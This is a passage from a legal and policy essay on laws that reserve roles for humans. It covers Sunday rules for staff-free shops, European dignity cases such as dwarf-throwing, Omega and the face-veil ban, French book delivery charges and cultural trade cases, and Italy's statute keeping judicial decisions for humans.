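The village of Rasdorf supported the bill, saying that rural staff-free shops could hardly survive without Sunday trade. It argued that older people who couldn't travel far could keep shopping for themselves and stay in their own homes longer, and that nurses and other shift workers could shop when their hours allowed. It added that people could still shop before or after church, or keep Sunday holy and shop on another day. A possible reply, based on the Constitutional Court's reasoning, is that one person's choice to shop can change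 the day for everyone else.

The office of Hesse's Catholic bishops accepted Sunday opening in villages that had no supermarket nearby. Tegut would keep its rural shops only if they could open on Sundays, so a Sunday ban would leave residents without a local shop on weekdays too. The bishops' office considered this a much stronger reason than a wish to shop on Sunday. It wanted the exemption to exclude towns and to stop large supermarkets from partitioning off a small automated section. It also wanted the law to explicitly ban repairs and security guards on Sundays.

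The union Verdi rejected the entire bill. It thought that opening automated shops on Sundays was incompatible with the constitution and that the sponsors' reasons could not justify a permanent exception. According to Ensor, Verdi and religious groups also feared that the exemption would lead to wider deregulation.

The retail federation HDE (2024) had a different complaint about the existing law. A shop that wants to open on a Sunday for a town festival usually needs a forecast that the festival will attract more visitors than the open shops will. HDE objected that courts often reject these forecasts and that unions had repeatedly stopped approved Sunday openings at short notice.

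Parliament passed the amendment and the teo shops reopened on Sundays. Aussiedlerbote reported that Tegut then planned new branches. The sponsors had proposed extending the state's law on shop hours until the end of 2030 to allow time to evaluate the change. Other retailers gained much less. A document from the Hessischer Landtag (2026) repeats that neither a shop's turnover nor its customers' everyday wish to shop is enough to justify a Sunday exception.

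### Bavaria's law and Regensburg's shorter hours

On 25 July 2025, Bavaria replaced the old federal rules on shop hours with its own law. It lets staff-free mini-supermarkets of up to 150 square metres open at any hour, including on Sundays. As in Hesse, the exemption applies only if no employees are present. The law sets a higher fine for having employees work in such a shop during general closing hours than for opening it when it should be closed.

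Bavarian towns may shorten the Sunday hours but must allow at least eight consecutive hours. Regensburg chose the minimum and limited its roughly fifteen automated shops to between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on Sundays and holidays. One operator, with a 23-square-metre shop in the old town, kept selling outside those hours. In April 2026, the city ordered it to stop and threatened a penalty of €1,000 for each violation. The dispute reached the Regensburg administrative court (VG Regensburg) in *Zum Begriff des normativen Ermessens* (2026).

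The city relied on residents' complaints that groups bought alcohol in the shops and drank it outside, sometimes with loud music, and that people left litter and urinated against walls. The operator replied that Sunday law exists to protect rest from work, which its shop did not affect, and that the city should use noise law against loud customers. It said it would lose its sixteen best hours on about seventy days a year. It also argued that the restriction was disproportionate because the city could have set later hours or restricted only the shops that caused trouble.

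The operator and the city disagreed about whether closing an automated shop takes staff. The operator said somebody would have to lock the door, since switching off the machines would also switch off the refrigeration. The city said it knew of two machines that could stop selling while keeping their contents cold.

The operator thought it unfair that restaurants could stay open in the evening. The city answered that restaurants have staff who can deal with noise and litter. This is a better argument for having a person in a shop than anything in Tegut's case, because it identifies something useful the person does besides selling. A town could instead adopt a milder rule that lets shops stay open later if they pay someone to keep order, though Bavaria's ban on employees in these shops during closing hours may prevent this.

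On 22 July 2026 the court refused to suspend the city's order, so the shop had to keep the shorter hours while its lawsuit continued.

### Verdi's constitutional complaint

The state laws also face a challenge from the other side, in a complaint that Verdi took to the Constitutional Court in July 2026. If the judges decide it on the merits, they will have to say how much of the 2009 ruling still applies when a shop has no employees.

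Verdi can point out that the Court's 2009 ruling struck down a Berlin law that let shops open for seven hours on four Sundays, while Hesse and Bavaria generally allow automated shops to open every Sunday. The ruling also treated customers as part of the disturbance and found that an everyday wish to shop did not justify Sunday opening. The convenience of automated shops is very close to that wish. But Berlin's law let every kind of shop open with staff, while the new laws cover only small shops without staff. Legislatures also have wide discretion over how to protect Sunday.

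Whether the exemptions can be defended could depend on how many shops open. A few dozen hardly change the character of a Sunday, but the exemptions set no limit, and cheaper automation would make more shops profitable. An exemption would be easiest to defend for a village's only grocery, for the reason the Catholic bishops gave, and much harder to defend for vending-machine shops selling alcohol and vapes in the middle of Regensburg.

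## Dwarf-throwing, laser games and face veils: bans based on dignity and living together

German courts kept staff-free shops closed on Sundays even though nobody had to work in them. European courts have also upheld bans on activities in which everyone took part willingly, because the courts thought these offended human dignity or damaged communal life. These aims are not economic, so a government might want to use them to defend reserving a role for humans. A French ruling of 1995 made respect for dignity part of *public order*, meaning the basic conditions and values of a community, which the state may protect even when the adults involved consent. EU law calls the related ground "public policy".

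### Manuel Wackenheim's job

In 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working for a company called Fun Production. Customers in discotheques competed to throw him farthest onto an air bed, and he wore padding copied from American football. On 25 October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a dwarf-throwing event planned for that day. The mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another in January 1992.

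Wackenheim and the company challenged both bans and won at first. French mayors may act to protect good order, safety and public health. A tribunal in Versailles held that, even if the show affronted human dignity, the mayor needed a special local reason to ban it. A tribunal in Marseille found that the show did not affront human dignity. Both towns appealed to the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court.

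Patrick Frydman, a member of the court whose role was to give it independent advice, thought the usual grounds for a ban were missing. Wackenheim had proper protection, and the few people who complained had not planned any protest. Dignity therefore had to justify the bans by itself, and Frydman (1995) argued in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* that it could. Customers, many of them drunk, picked Wackenheim up by a handle like a suitcase. The show reduced a person to a projectile, and its advertising relied on the public's curiosity about his disability.

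The Conseil d'Etat agreed in *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), holding that respect for human dignity is part of public order and that a mayor may ban an attraction that violates it whatever the local circumstances. It made no difference that Wackenheim took part freely, for pay and with protection. Freedom of work and trade did not help him either, because only a ban could prevent the violation. The town is now proud of the case and marked its thirtieth anniversary with a week of talks on human dignity (Morsang-sur-Orge, 2025).

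Wackenheim had been unemployed and lonely before he joined the show, which paid him 20,000 francs a month (about €3,000). After the ruling the company stopped organising the events, and he was out of work again. He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He said that there was no work for dwarves in France, that his job did not affront human dignity, and that "dignity consists in having a job".

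France replied that the treaty does not protect freedom of employment. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the UN Human Rights Committee dismissed most of Wackenheim's claims as inadmissible and considered only whether the ban was discriminatory. It decided that the ban was not discriminatory, because it applied only to people with dwarfism for the reason that only they could be thrown, and because it was necessary to protect public order. The Committee never decided whether France had harmed his dignity by taking away his job.

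### Omega's laser game

Omega, a German company, opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn in August 1994. Players carried laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns and fired at sensors fixed in the corridors and on other players' jackets. Six weeks later the city's police authority banned games of "playing at killing" people and set a fine of 10,000 marks for each game played. Omega challenged the order up to Germany's Federal Administrative Court. Omega argued that the ban restricted free movement, because its equipment came from a British company, Pulsar, which sold the same game lawfully in Britain.

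The German court held that a game can violate dignity by encouraging an attitude in the player that denies other people's right to respect, although it did not think that Omega's players degraded each other. It added that nobody can waive human dignity for entertainment. But it was unsure whether EU law allowed Germany to ban something that other member states permitted, so it asked the EU Court of Justice.

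The Court ruled for Bonn in October 2004, in a judgment reprinted in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*. A state can rely on public policy only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society", and it cannot widen that concept as it likes. But what counts as a threat may vary between countries and periods, so the ban could be lawful even though Britain allowed the game. The Court treated dignity as a general principle of EU law, and protecting it was therefore a legitimate aim. The Court also found the ban proportionate, since Omega could still let people shoot at fixed targets.

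Barcelona lost its taxi case partly because it had no study of what its cap on private-hire cars would achieve. Bonn had no study of how laser games affect players either, but the Court did not ask for one and accepted the German courts' view of what the German constitution required. A government that could base a rule reserving a role for humans on dignity in its own constitution would therefore need less evidence than Barcelona did. The rule would still have to be narrow, and the country's own courts would first have to agree that a machine in that role offended dignity.

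### France's ban on face veils

A French law of October 2010 banned people in public places from wearing clothing designed to hide the face. Offenders could be fined €150 or ordered to take a citizenship course. In *S.A.S. v. France*, a Muslim woman who sometimes chose to wear a full-face veil challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights (2014), which is separate from the EU's courts.

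The government relied on public safety and on three social values. It argued that the veil denied women equality with men, and that it "effaced" women from public space, which was dehumanising whether they wanted it or not. It also argued that people who hide their faces refuse to "live together" (*vivre ensemble*) with others, because the face shows both a person's individuality and the humanity they share with the people they meet.

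The judges rejected equality and dignity as grounds for the ban, according to a summary by İnanç Özgürlüğü Girişimi, a Turkish initiative for freedom of belief. They also thought a general ban went further than public safety required. But they accepted "living together" as a legitimate aim, reasoning that other people have a right to a social space that makes living together easier. They acknowledged that such a flexible idea could be abused, but upheld the ban by fifteen votes to two. Yeginsu and Elliott, writing on Oxford University Press's blog, attribute the result to the light penalties and to the Court's view that the ban was a "choice of society" that France could make.

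The two dissenters, Angelika Nussberger and Helena Jäderblom, called the idea "far-fetched and vague". They pointed out that people can interact without seeing each other's whole face. They also thought the right to private life includes a right not to interact with strangers, which they called "the right to be an outsider" (reported in the Cambridge International Law Journal). The law blog Strasbourg Observers (2014) asked what kind of right "living together" was supposed to be, since neither France nor any other country recognised it in law.

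There was also some evidence that the ban had the opposite effect. Ghent University's Human Rights Centre told the Court about interviews with 27 women in Belgium who wore the veil or had worn it. It said women had responded to the bans by going out less, which left them more isolated. The French government objected that the samples were small and that researchers had found the women through one another. That was a fair criticism, but the government had the burden of justifying the ban.

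In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee reached the opposite conclusion from the Strasbourg court. In *Yaker v. France* and a companion case, it found that France had violated two women's freedom of religion and discriminated against them. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Committee considered "living together" too vague and said that France had shown no rational link between the idea and other people's rights. The Committee's chair, Yuval Shany, told UN News, in *French full-body veil ban, violated women's freedom of religion*, that he and many other members regarded the veil as a form of oppression but thought that a general criminal ban failed to balance public interests against individual rights. The Committee's decisions carry less legal force than Strasbourg judgments, and France kept its ban.

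### Could "living together" justify a staffed till?

"Living together" is a better ground than dignity for reserving some roles for humans. The case note *When the European Court of Human Rights Encounters the Face* describes the judgment as resting on the "face-to-face encounter". A government could argue that automated shops, surgeries and public offices leave people with fewer such encounters. A rule requiring staffed tills would also demand less than France's veil ban, because it would cost businesses money rather than make women choose between their religion and the law.

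An automated shop could cause a greater loss of contact than a face veil, because people can still talk to a veiled woman, while the shop may have nobody in it. But the French law only required people who were already in public to show their faces, whereas a staffing rule makes a shop pay someone to be there. The government would also have to explain why customers can't find company elsewhere. The dissenters' right to be an outsider is relevant too, because some shoppers use a machine to avoid talking. Rhode Island's ratio leaves them that choice, which a ban on self-checkouts would remove.

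In an EU free-movement case, judges would probably also ask whether cashiers and customers actually talk to each other. National constitutions do not give "living together" a fixed meaning comparable to Germany's guarantee of dignity, so judges might not be as lenient as they were in *Omega*.

### Dignity as a claim and as a limit

Wackenheim and the mayor both appealed to dignity, but they meant different things by it. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword distinguishes the two meanings in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*. In the first sense, dignity is the basis of a person's rights, so that person can invoke it against others. In the second, it is a source of duties that people owe to their communities and to themselves, so it can limit what they may choose. Wackenheim claimed his dignity in the first sense, and the Conseil d'Etat used the second to override him.

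The obvious objection to these bans is that they are paternalistic. The applicant in *S.A.S.* accused France of punishing the women it said it was protecting, and Wackenheim's lawyer asked whether courts were now "to rule on citizens' happiness". Frydman replied that the law often protects people from themselves, for example by requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets. The comparison isn't close, because a driver who puts on a seat belt can still drive, whereas Wackenheim lost his income and got nothing he wanted in return.

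Frydman's better reply was that the show also humiliated other people with dwarfism. Their national association had condemned it, saying that the public would have been unanimously outraged if an animal had been treated the same way. On this view, the ban protected people who had never agreed to the show, so it was not paternalistic towards them. But this justification depends on harm to others, and a court could reasonably ask how strong the evidence of that harm is. The German argument in *Omega* also depends on harm to others, since it concerns what players might come to think of other people.

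The Strasbourg judges would not let France use dignity to justify banning the veil for women who chose to wear it. They had no evidence that these women meant to show contempt for anyone. Frydman thought that in the discotheques, contempt for a disabled person was part of the entertainment. That difference gives a sensible limit to the second idea of dignity, though courts may not keep to it. Frydman recalled that the Conseil d'Etat had let a mayor ban a boxing match in 1924 as contrary to "moral hygiene". He expected judges to keep the concept of dignity narrow, but in January 2014 the Conseil d'Etat relied on it to stop a show by the comedian Dieudonné. The textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* describes the order as controversial.

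### Being judged, punished or nursed by a machine

These bans concern how people treat or face one another, whereas automation removes a person from the situation. If the discotheque had thrown a robot, nobody would have been reduced to an object, and the French ban would have lost its main justification. A German court might still have objected to a robot built to look like someone with dwarfism. Dignity can therefore be a reason to automate. Giving a degrading job to a machine ends the degradation, though the worker may lose their living, as Wackenheim did.

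Dignity is a stronger ground for restricting AI when a machine decides something about a person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, examiners used algorithms to grade students who could not sit their exams. In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen objected that this reduced students to "mere statistics". She argues that dignity consists of people's status as beings who can reason and choose, and their right to be treated in a way that respects those abilities. Norway's data protection authority found that one exam board, the International Baccalaureate, had not processed grades fairly, accurately or transparently, and asked it to correct the grades.

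Brownsword gives the example of a lender who turns a man down because a previous occupant of his house failed to repay loans. An English tribunal held in 1991 that using such data was unfair to the individual, even though it helped to predict who would repay. The lender treats the applicant as an instance of a type, as the people who threw Wackenheim treated him, and disregards what the applicant himself has done.

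The objection is strongest in criminal justice. Criminal law normally punishes people for what they chose to do. If the police detain someone because an algorithm matches him to past offenders, he loses his freedom for something he has not done. A more accurate algorithm would make fewer mistakes, but the people it flagged would still be detained without having chosen to commit a crime.

Putting a human in the loop may not answer these objections. Ulgen warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, and an official who only reads out a score treats the defendant no better than the machine would. The defendant needs a decision based on his own conduct, an explanation of it and a chance to challenge it. Brownsword thinks that due process may well include a final hearing before a human. This is one argument among others for having human judges.

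Nursing is a harder case because patients want different things. A machine that washes a confused patient on a fixed schedule may treat her like an object, though an overworked nurse may do the same. Another patient might much prefer a machine's help with using the toilet to a stranger's. If dignity is the patient's own claim, the law should let her insist on a human carer but not force one on her. If dignity limits what people may choose, the state could forbid care without humans even for patients who prefer it, as the mayor stopped Wackenheim from doing a job he liked. The first approach seems better for competent adults. The case for guaranteeing a human carer is stronger for patients who can no longer express a preference, because someone needs to notice when the treatment distresses them.

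### Losing a job to a machine

Wackenheim argued that dignity consists in having a job, a claim that people replaced by AI would like a court to accept. The Conseil d'Etat instead used dignity to justify ending his job, and the UN committee did not decide the claim. If dignity did not protect him when the state deliberately ended his work, it is a weak basis for requiring a private employer to keep a cashier.

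A defender of cashiers could answer that their job, unlike Wackenheim's, is not degrading, so there is no dignity-based argument against keeping it. That still would not show that replacing cashiers is an affront to their dignity. A supermarket that installs self-checkouts no more treats its cashiers as objects than one that closes a branch. It might dismiss them disrespectfully, for example by giving no reasons or letting software choose who goes. Labour law can deal with that by requiring consultation, notice or human review, but the supermarket could still cut the jobs.

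Ulgen opens her chapter with a passage from Robert Tressell's novel *The Ragged Trousered Philanthropists*, in which a few people own the machines, no longer need workers and leave them to starve. That would certainly violate dignity, because the workers starve and the owners have power over everyone else. A state could prevent the starvation with a guaranteed income, without reserving any jobs for humans. The owners' power would be harder to deal with and is closer to the worry about disempowerment.

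### Brownsword's conditions for human agency

Brownsword has a third idea of dignity, which concerns a whole society more than any individual. He argues that regulators must protect three sets of conditions before they weigh up anything else:

1. People must be able to survive, which requires food, health and a habitable planet.
2. They must be able to act as agents, choosing their own aims and forming their own identities.
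3. They must be able to develop as moral agents, who work out what is right and freely do it.

Dignity in this third sense consists in doing what one judges to be right when one could have done otherwise, and it belongs to the last condition. A society could meet one condition and fail another. For example, if machines kept a few humans as well-fed exhibits in a zoo, those humans would survive but would no longer be agents.

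People could lose the third condition without anyone forcing them. Brownsword borrows an example from the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, whose character Diana has a digital assistant that organises her life. Diana still exercises her own judgement if she uses the assistant to test her moral thinking, but not if she habitually lets it decide, however good its advice. Brownsword suggests that assistants might be allowed to prompt moral questions, but that offering moral advice might be "one functionality too many". He was writing in 2017 about products such as Siri and Cortana, whereas current chatbots offer moral advice to anyone who asks.

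This argument avoids the problem in Wackenheim's case because it rests on a shared interest rather than on a claim that Diana's choice degrades her. On this view, everyone has an interest in living among people who can still make moral judgements, much as everyone has an interest in clean air. Brownsword would therefore accept precautions before anyone had proved the damage. Critics of precaution object that its supporters ignore the benefits people give up. He replies that those benefits are worth less than the conditions that make any choice possible.

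It is less clear that the argument requires reserving roles for humans. According to Brownsword, dignity does not always require a human in the loop, even when a machine may take a life. If a community has debated how driverless cars should behave in an emergency and designers follow its decision, people have exercised their moral judgement in advance. Dignity depends on their taking responsibility for what they leave to machines. On this view, the human monitor that Minneapolis councillors wanted in every robotaxi would do little for dignity, and a public vote on how robotaxis behave might do much more.

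Brownsword also admits he cannot say how much automation is too much. Locks and safes have long kept people from stealing without destroying their ability to be honest. He compares the problem to a rising temperature, where each step is only a matter of degree but people are comfortable at only some points on the scale. He proposes that international agencies monitor the conditions and that national commissions help each society decide which uses of machines it will accept.

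No court has adopted this test, and it would be hard to apply to one law at a time. Replacing every cashier would probably leave people's moral judgement intact. Replacing most of the doctors, teachers and officials who make difficult decisions might weaken it, but a challenger to a law protecting any one of these professions could argue that the others were enough to sustain it.

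## Book prices and film quotas: protecting culture from cheaper supply

Culture has worked better than dignity or "living together" would as a ground for protecting shops from cheaper competitors. Since 2023, France has made book delivery more expensive so that more people will buy books in shops, and the rule has survived a challenge from Amazon. It protects a network of staffed shops from a retailer that needs no shops, though it does not require bookshops to employ anyone.

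### France's fixed prices and delivery charge

Under a French law of 10 August 1981, the publisher or importer of a book sets its retail price, and shops may take no more than 5 per cent off. A supermarket therefore cannot draw in customers with half-price bestsellers. The usual argument for such laws is that bookshops need the profits from popular titles in order to stock slow-selling ones.

Online retailers could not undercut bookshops by much, but they could deliver for free. In 2014 parliament banned free delivery and the 5 per cent discount on books sent to customers. Amazon and the website of Fnac, a large French chain, responded by charging one cent for delivery, according to a government evaluation published by Vie publique, an official information site. Small shops could not match that. In 2023 a bookshop typically paid the post office €7.04 before tax to send one or two books to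 someone's home.

Another law, passed in December 2021, required ministers to set a minimum delivery charge. They chose €3 for orders of new books worth less than €35. For larger orders, a charge of one cent is still enough. Collection from a shop that sells books can be free.

The charge took effect on 7 October 2023, and a dispute followed over what counted as such a shop. Amazon offered free collection from automatic lockers. The Médiateur du livre (2025), an official who handles disputes in the book trade, reported that other problems with collection points were nearly settled but that Amazon still disagreed about lockers. In September 2026, Amazon began charging the €3 for lockers too (Jonniaux, 2026, *Finalement, Amazon renonce à la livraison gratuite de ses livres en lockers*).

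### Amazon's challenge

In May 2023, Amazon asked the Conseil d'État to annul the delivery fee. It later told EU judges that the fee was discriminatory and protectionist, according to Reuters' *Amazon tells EU court French book delivery fee is protectionist* (2025). The accusation of protectionism was serious because a purely economic aim could not justify the fee under EU law.

The French court asked the EU Court of Justice which rules applied. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Ministre de la Culture* (2025), case C-366/24, the Court held that measures to protect cultural diversity fall outside the EU's directives on services and online commerce, so Amazon could not use those directives to challenge the delivery charge. The charge still had to comply with the rules on free movement of goods. The Court found that it restricted that movement because it raises the total price of books that customers don't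 collect from a shop, and sellers based in other member states are less able to offer collection. The Court left the French judges to decide whether protecting culture justified the restriction.

In *Société Amazon EU* (2026), the Conseil d'État accepted that bookshops help to give readers a wide choice of books and contribute to cultural life across France. It found that near-free delivery by the biggest online sellers threatened the balance between different ways of selling books, and that parliament was entitled to preserve that balance.

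Amazon said the charge was unnecessary because shops' share of book sales had been stable since 2002. The judges replied that France had so many bookshops because governments had supported them for decades, and that the charge was part of this support. That may be true, but it is hard to disprove, because the government could also have cited a decline in the shops as a reason for the charge.

Amazon also argued that its enormous catalogue did as much for cultural diversity as any bookshop. The judges answered that the aim was to keep a variety of sellers as well as of books. They dismissed the objection that the charge helped independent bookshops but also large chains such as Fnac, which have shops and strong websites.

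The judges then considered milder measures. They thought it impractical to charge for delivery only when a book was available through other channels. Cheaper postage for independent bookshops would have been simpler and would not have made online customers pay more. The judges rejected it partly because it would have cost the state money and because they did not think it would bring as many people into shops.

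Unlike Barcelona in its taxi case, France had evidence of its measure's effects. The government gave parliament an evaluation of the charge in October 2025, more than two years after ministers had set the amount. Amazon objected that the state had to justify the charge as of the date of its adoption, but the Conseil d'État relied on the later evidence.

### Cultural rules in other EU cases

The French judges could draw on an earlier ruling about Austria, where the law barred importers of German-language books from charging less than the price in the country of publication. In August 2006 LIBRO, a large chain that sold mostly books from abroad, advertised German books below that price. The Fachverband der Buch- und Medienwirtschaft, the trade association responsible for publishing the prices, went to court.

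The Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled for LIBRO in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-531/07* (2009). It accepted that protecting books as cultural objects can justify restricting trade. But Austrian publishers could set prices to suit the Austrian market, while importers had to follow prices set for Germany. Austria could have protected books just as well by letting importers or foreign publishers set their own Austrian prices. In *Cultural Diversity ‘Under Review’* (2010), the legal scholar Ferri took the case as evidence that the EU's cultural exceptions were still narrow.

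Spain successfully defended a rule on films the same year. The rule required television companies to spend 5 per cent of their revenue on European films, and 60 per cent of that money on films in one of Spain's official languages. The companies' association, UTECA, complained that the language requirement mostly benefited Spanish producers. In *Unión de Televisiones Comerciales Asociadas (UTECA) v Administración General del Estado* (2009), case C-222/07, the Court agreed that the requirement restricted several freedoms but upheld it, noting that it affected only 3 per cent of the companies' revenue. The Court considered an advantage for Spanish producers inherent in promoting Spain's languages. It also held that Spain did not need to show that each film had cultural merit, because language and culture are "intrinsically linked".

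Spain had lost an earlier case over a rule that let distributors dub films from outside the EU only if they also distributed Spanish ones. *The EU media market and the interplay between the legislature* recounts that the Court found this rule discriminatory and economically motivated. Both rules sent business to Spanish film-makers, but a French company could qualify for the broadcasters' money by shooting a film in Catalan, whereas the dubbing rule favoured films for being Spanish. A government is much more likely to win such a case if it can describe what it values without naming its own producers.

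### Films, magazines and morals in trade law

World trade law is less generous to culture than EU law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not treat imported goods worse than similar domestic ones, and no general exception covers culture. A government has to fit its measure into one of several narrower provisions:

- The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, lets countries reserve a share of cinema screen time for national films.
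- Both the GATT and the agreement on services allow measures necessary to protect public morals.
- The services agreement also allows measures necessary to maintain public order, under nearly the same test that the EU judges applied to Bonn's ban on laser games.

European film rules mostly survive because the EU has not agreed to open film and television under the services agreement. Many of the agreement's duties bind a country only in sectors it has agreed to open.

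Canada had no such exemption when it tried to protect its magazines. American publishers were selling "split-run" editions, which carried much the same articles as the American editions but with advertisements aimed at Canadians. Since the publishers had already recovered the cost of the articles in the United States, they could sell this advertising cheaply. Canada banned imports of these editions, and when *Sports Illustrated* avoided the ban by sending its pages electronically to a Canadian printer, Canada imposed an 80 per cent tax on the value of the advertisements.

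The United States challenged these measures and won in 1997 in *Canada–Periodicals*. Canada argued that a magazine written for Canadians was a different product from one written for Americans. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tax because the two kinds of magazine competed for the same readers and advertisers, and because it was designed to protect Canadian magazines. The panel that first heard the case said that Canada's ability to protect its cultural identity was not at issue.

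China allowed only state-owned companies to import books, films and recordings. It argued that this was necessary to protect public morals because importers had to check the content. In *China–Publications* (2009), the WTO's judges accepted that screening content could protect public morals, but not that importers had to be state-owned. The United States had suggested that the Chinese government check the content itself and let other companies import, and China failed to show that it could not do this.

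Many governments wanted a stronger legal basis for cultural policy, and in 2005 they adopted a UNESCO convention on the diversity of cultural expressions. It affirms that states may support their own culture. Article 20 requires member states to take the convention into account when they interpret other treaties, as the Conseil d'État did in the Amazon case. But the article also provides that the convention does not change their obligations under those treaties. The United States, which brought both WTO cases, voted against the convention and has never joined it.

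### Prices, titles and bookshops

Economists used to expect fixed prices to make books more expensive and reduce sales, but increase the number of titles. *Beyond the Dogma of the Fixed Book Price Agreement* reached that conclusion from theory, and better data have since supported only part of it.

The most careful study, *Cultural Exception* (Genakos, Pagliero and colleagues, 2025), compares prices of the same titles in Italy and Switzerland before and after September 2011, when Italy capped discounts on new books at 15 per cent. Switzerland, where many people also read Italian, had no such cap. The study uses monthly sales of every book from 2009 to 2014.

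Italian book prices rose by only 1.4 per cent on average. Independent bookshops raised theirs by 7.8 per cent, while chains cut theirs slightly. Publishers did not bring out more new titles. Customers did buy a wider range of existing titles, especially from independents, so the cap seems to have helped readers find books more than it helped authors publish them.

Genakos and colleagues estimate that higher prices cost readers about €39 million over two years, and that better service was worth about €116 million to them. Before the cap, a customer could ask a bookseller for advice and then buy the book more cheaply elsewhere, so shops had little reason to give it. The €116 million estimate is less reliable than the price results because it comes from a model of Italian demand without the Swiss comparison, and could therefore include an increase in demand that had other causes. Online shops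 also had only about a tenth of the Italian market at the time, which limits the study's relevance to a government worried about Amazon.

Williams (2024), in *Empirical Effects of Resale Price Maintenance*, compared European countries with and without fixed book prices between 2008 and 2019. Sales held up better in the countries with fixed prices, and average prices were no higher. He suggests that keeping more retailers in business strengthens publishers' bargaining position, which offsets the pressure on prices. The countries were few and differ in other ways.

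Evidence on the shops is weaker. Britain's fixed-price agreement collapsed in the mid-1990s, and the number of independent bookshops fell by about 12 per cent between 1995 and 2001. In Germany, which kept fixed prices, the number fell by 3 per cent between 1995 and 2002. This comparison comes from research for the German book trade, summarised by the International Publishers Association. The same research found that when a German bookshop closed, people bought about 6,100 fewer books a year, which means many of its customers did not simply move online.

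France had just over 4,000 independent bookshops in 2019, over 20 per cent more than ten years earlier, according to a report by the French Senate. Yet their share of the market fell by nearly three percentage points between 2006 and 2019, to 22.5 per cent. Fixed prices may have helped the shops stay open without stopping their customers from buying elsewhere.

All these figures predate the delivery charge. The French government judged the charge's effect by comparing actual sales with a forecast, based on earlier sales, of what would have happened without it. The Ministère de la Culture says the charge met its aims without harming the market or penalising rural and poorer readers. But the ministry was assessing its own policy, and a forecast can't separate the charge from anything else that changed in late 2023. The Conseil d'État noted that poorer and rural readers were making a growing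 share of their purchases from the largest online retailers. The judges took this as a sign that the charge had not shut these readers out, though it also means that many of them pay it.

### From national culture to human-made culture

French book law fixes prices regardless of who wrote the book. A translated Japanese novel has a fixed price, and so would a novel written by AI if a publisher brought one out. The law protects the way books reach readers. AI raises the question of whether a state could also protect human authorship.

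Private bodies have gone furthest. In January 2026 the music industry group that runs Sweden's official singles chart excluded a popular song because it was mainly AI-generated. The same month Bandcamp, an online music shop, banned music made wholly or largely by AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has offered a "Human Authored" mark for books since early 2025. These bodies choose what to list, sell or certify, so they do not have to justify their rules under free-movement or trade law as a government would, and a musician whom Bandcamp rejects can go to another website.

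Like the dockworkers, actors have relied on bargaining. The 2023 contract between the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the film studios required studios to notify the union and bargain with it before using a computer-generated performer in place of a human one. In September 2025 the union condemned the promotion of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character, as an actress.

Legislatures have mostly required disclosure. A New York law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose when an ad uses a synthetic performer, but still lets them use one. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic works.

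American copyright law gives human work a larger advantage. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Anyone may therefore copy a picture that a machine made by itself, so such pictures are harder to profit from. The rule has less effect on people who use AI as a tool, because they can still own what they contributed.

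Canada has come closest to extending a preference for national creators into a preference for human ones. Its broadcasting regulator decides whether a programme counts as Canadian partly by whether Canadians hold the key creative jobs, such as director and screenwriter. When it revised the definition in November 2025, it said that people, not AI, must fill those jobs. Producers can still use an AI screenwriter, but they get no credit towards Canadian status for that job.

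A European government that wanted to go further could require radio stations to play a minimum share of human-made songs. *UTECA* would help the government defend this rule, because the rule would not specify the musicians' nationality and benefiting local musicians would not by itself make it unlawful. The government could also adapt the Conseil d'État's answer to Amazon and argue that, although AI can supply more songs than any listener could hear, a large catalogue from a few systems might still leave fewer people making music.

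The rule would be harder to defend as necessary, because stations could label AI songs instead, or the state could fund musicians. A government would need evidence that these measures were too weak and that AI music was pushing human work out of listeners' reach. It would also have to define a human-made song. A singer may use software to correct her pitch, write a bass line or produce the entire backing track, and a station could not easily check which.

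Trade law might be less of an obstacle than it was to Canada's protection of its magazines, since the quota would treat human singers from Nashville and Lyon alike. But if most AI music came from abroad, the exporting country could argue that the quota was disguised protectionism. *Canada–Periodicals* suggests that WTO judges would consider whether human and AI songs compete for the same listeners, which they plainly do.

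The government might then appeal to public morals. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that moral objections to the way hunters killed seals could justify an EU ban on seal products, although it ruled against the way the EU had applied an exception for indigenous hunters. How a product is made can therefore matter morally even when the buyer cannot see the difference. But while many Europeans thought the seal hunt was cruel, it is less obvious that they think it wrong to listen to a song made by a machine.

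The UNESCO convention supports both sides of this argument. It defines cultural expressions as those that result from the creativity of "individuals, groups and societies", which seems to exclude work made by a machine alone. Yet it protects the many ways of creating and distributing culture "whatever the means and technologies used", and a composer could fairly describe AI as one of those technologies.

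A deeper disagreement is about what people want from culture. If they want good songs, a rule against AI music makes them worse off whenever the machine's song is better. If they also want to know what another person felt or noticed, a machine can't supply that, however well it writes. Accurate labels would serve both kinds of listener. A quota goes further, and the case for it depends on the claim that a society needs people to keep making music even when most listeners would be content without them. The case for protecting India's handloom cloth is similar, since buyers may also be satisfied with machine-made cloth. The case for music is stronger in one respect, because songs influence how people see themselves and one another. A society that left most of its songs to a few companies' models would give those companies some of that influence.

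## Judges: why decisions in court are kept for humans

A judge can imprison people or remove their children without their consent, and defendants can't choose another court the way listeners who dislike AI music can choose other music. Several legal systems have now stated that only a human may make such decisions.

### Rules on AI in court

Italy's Law 132/2025 is one of the plainest statutes (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Article 15 leaves every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings to the *magistrato*, a term that covers prosecutors as well as judges. Riva Crugnola (2026) calls this a *riserva di umanità*, a reservation to humans. The law is looser for lawyers and other professionals, who may use AI for support as long as their own intellectual work predominates.

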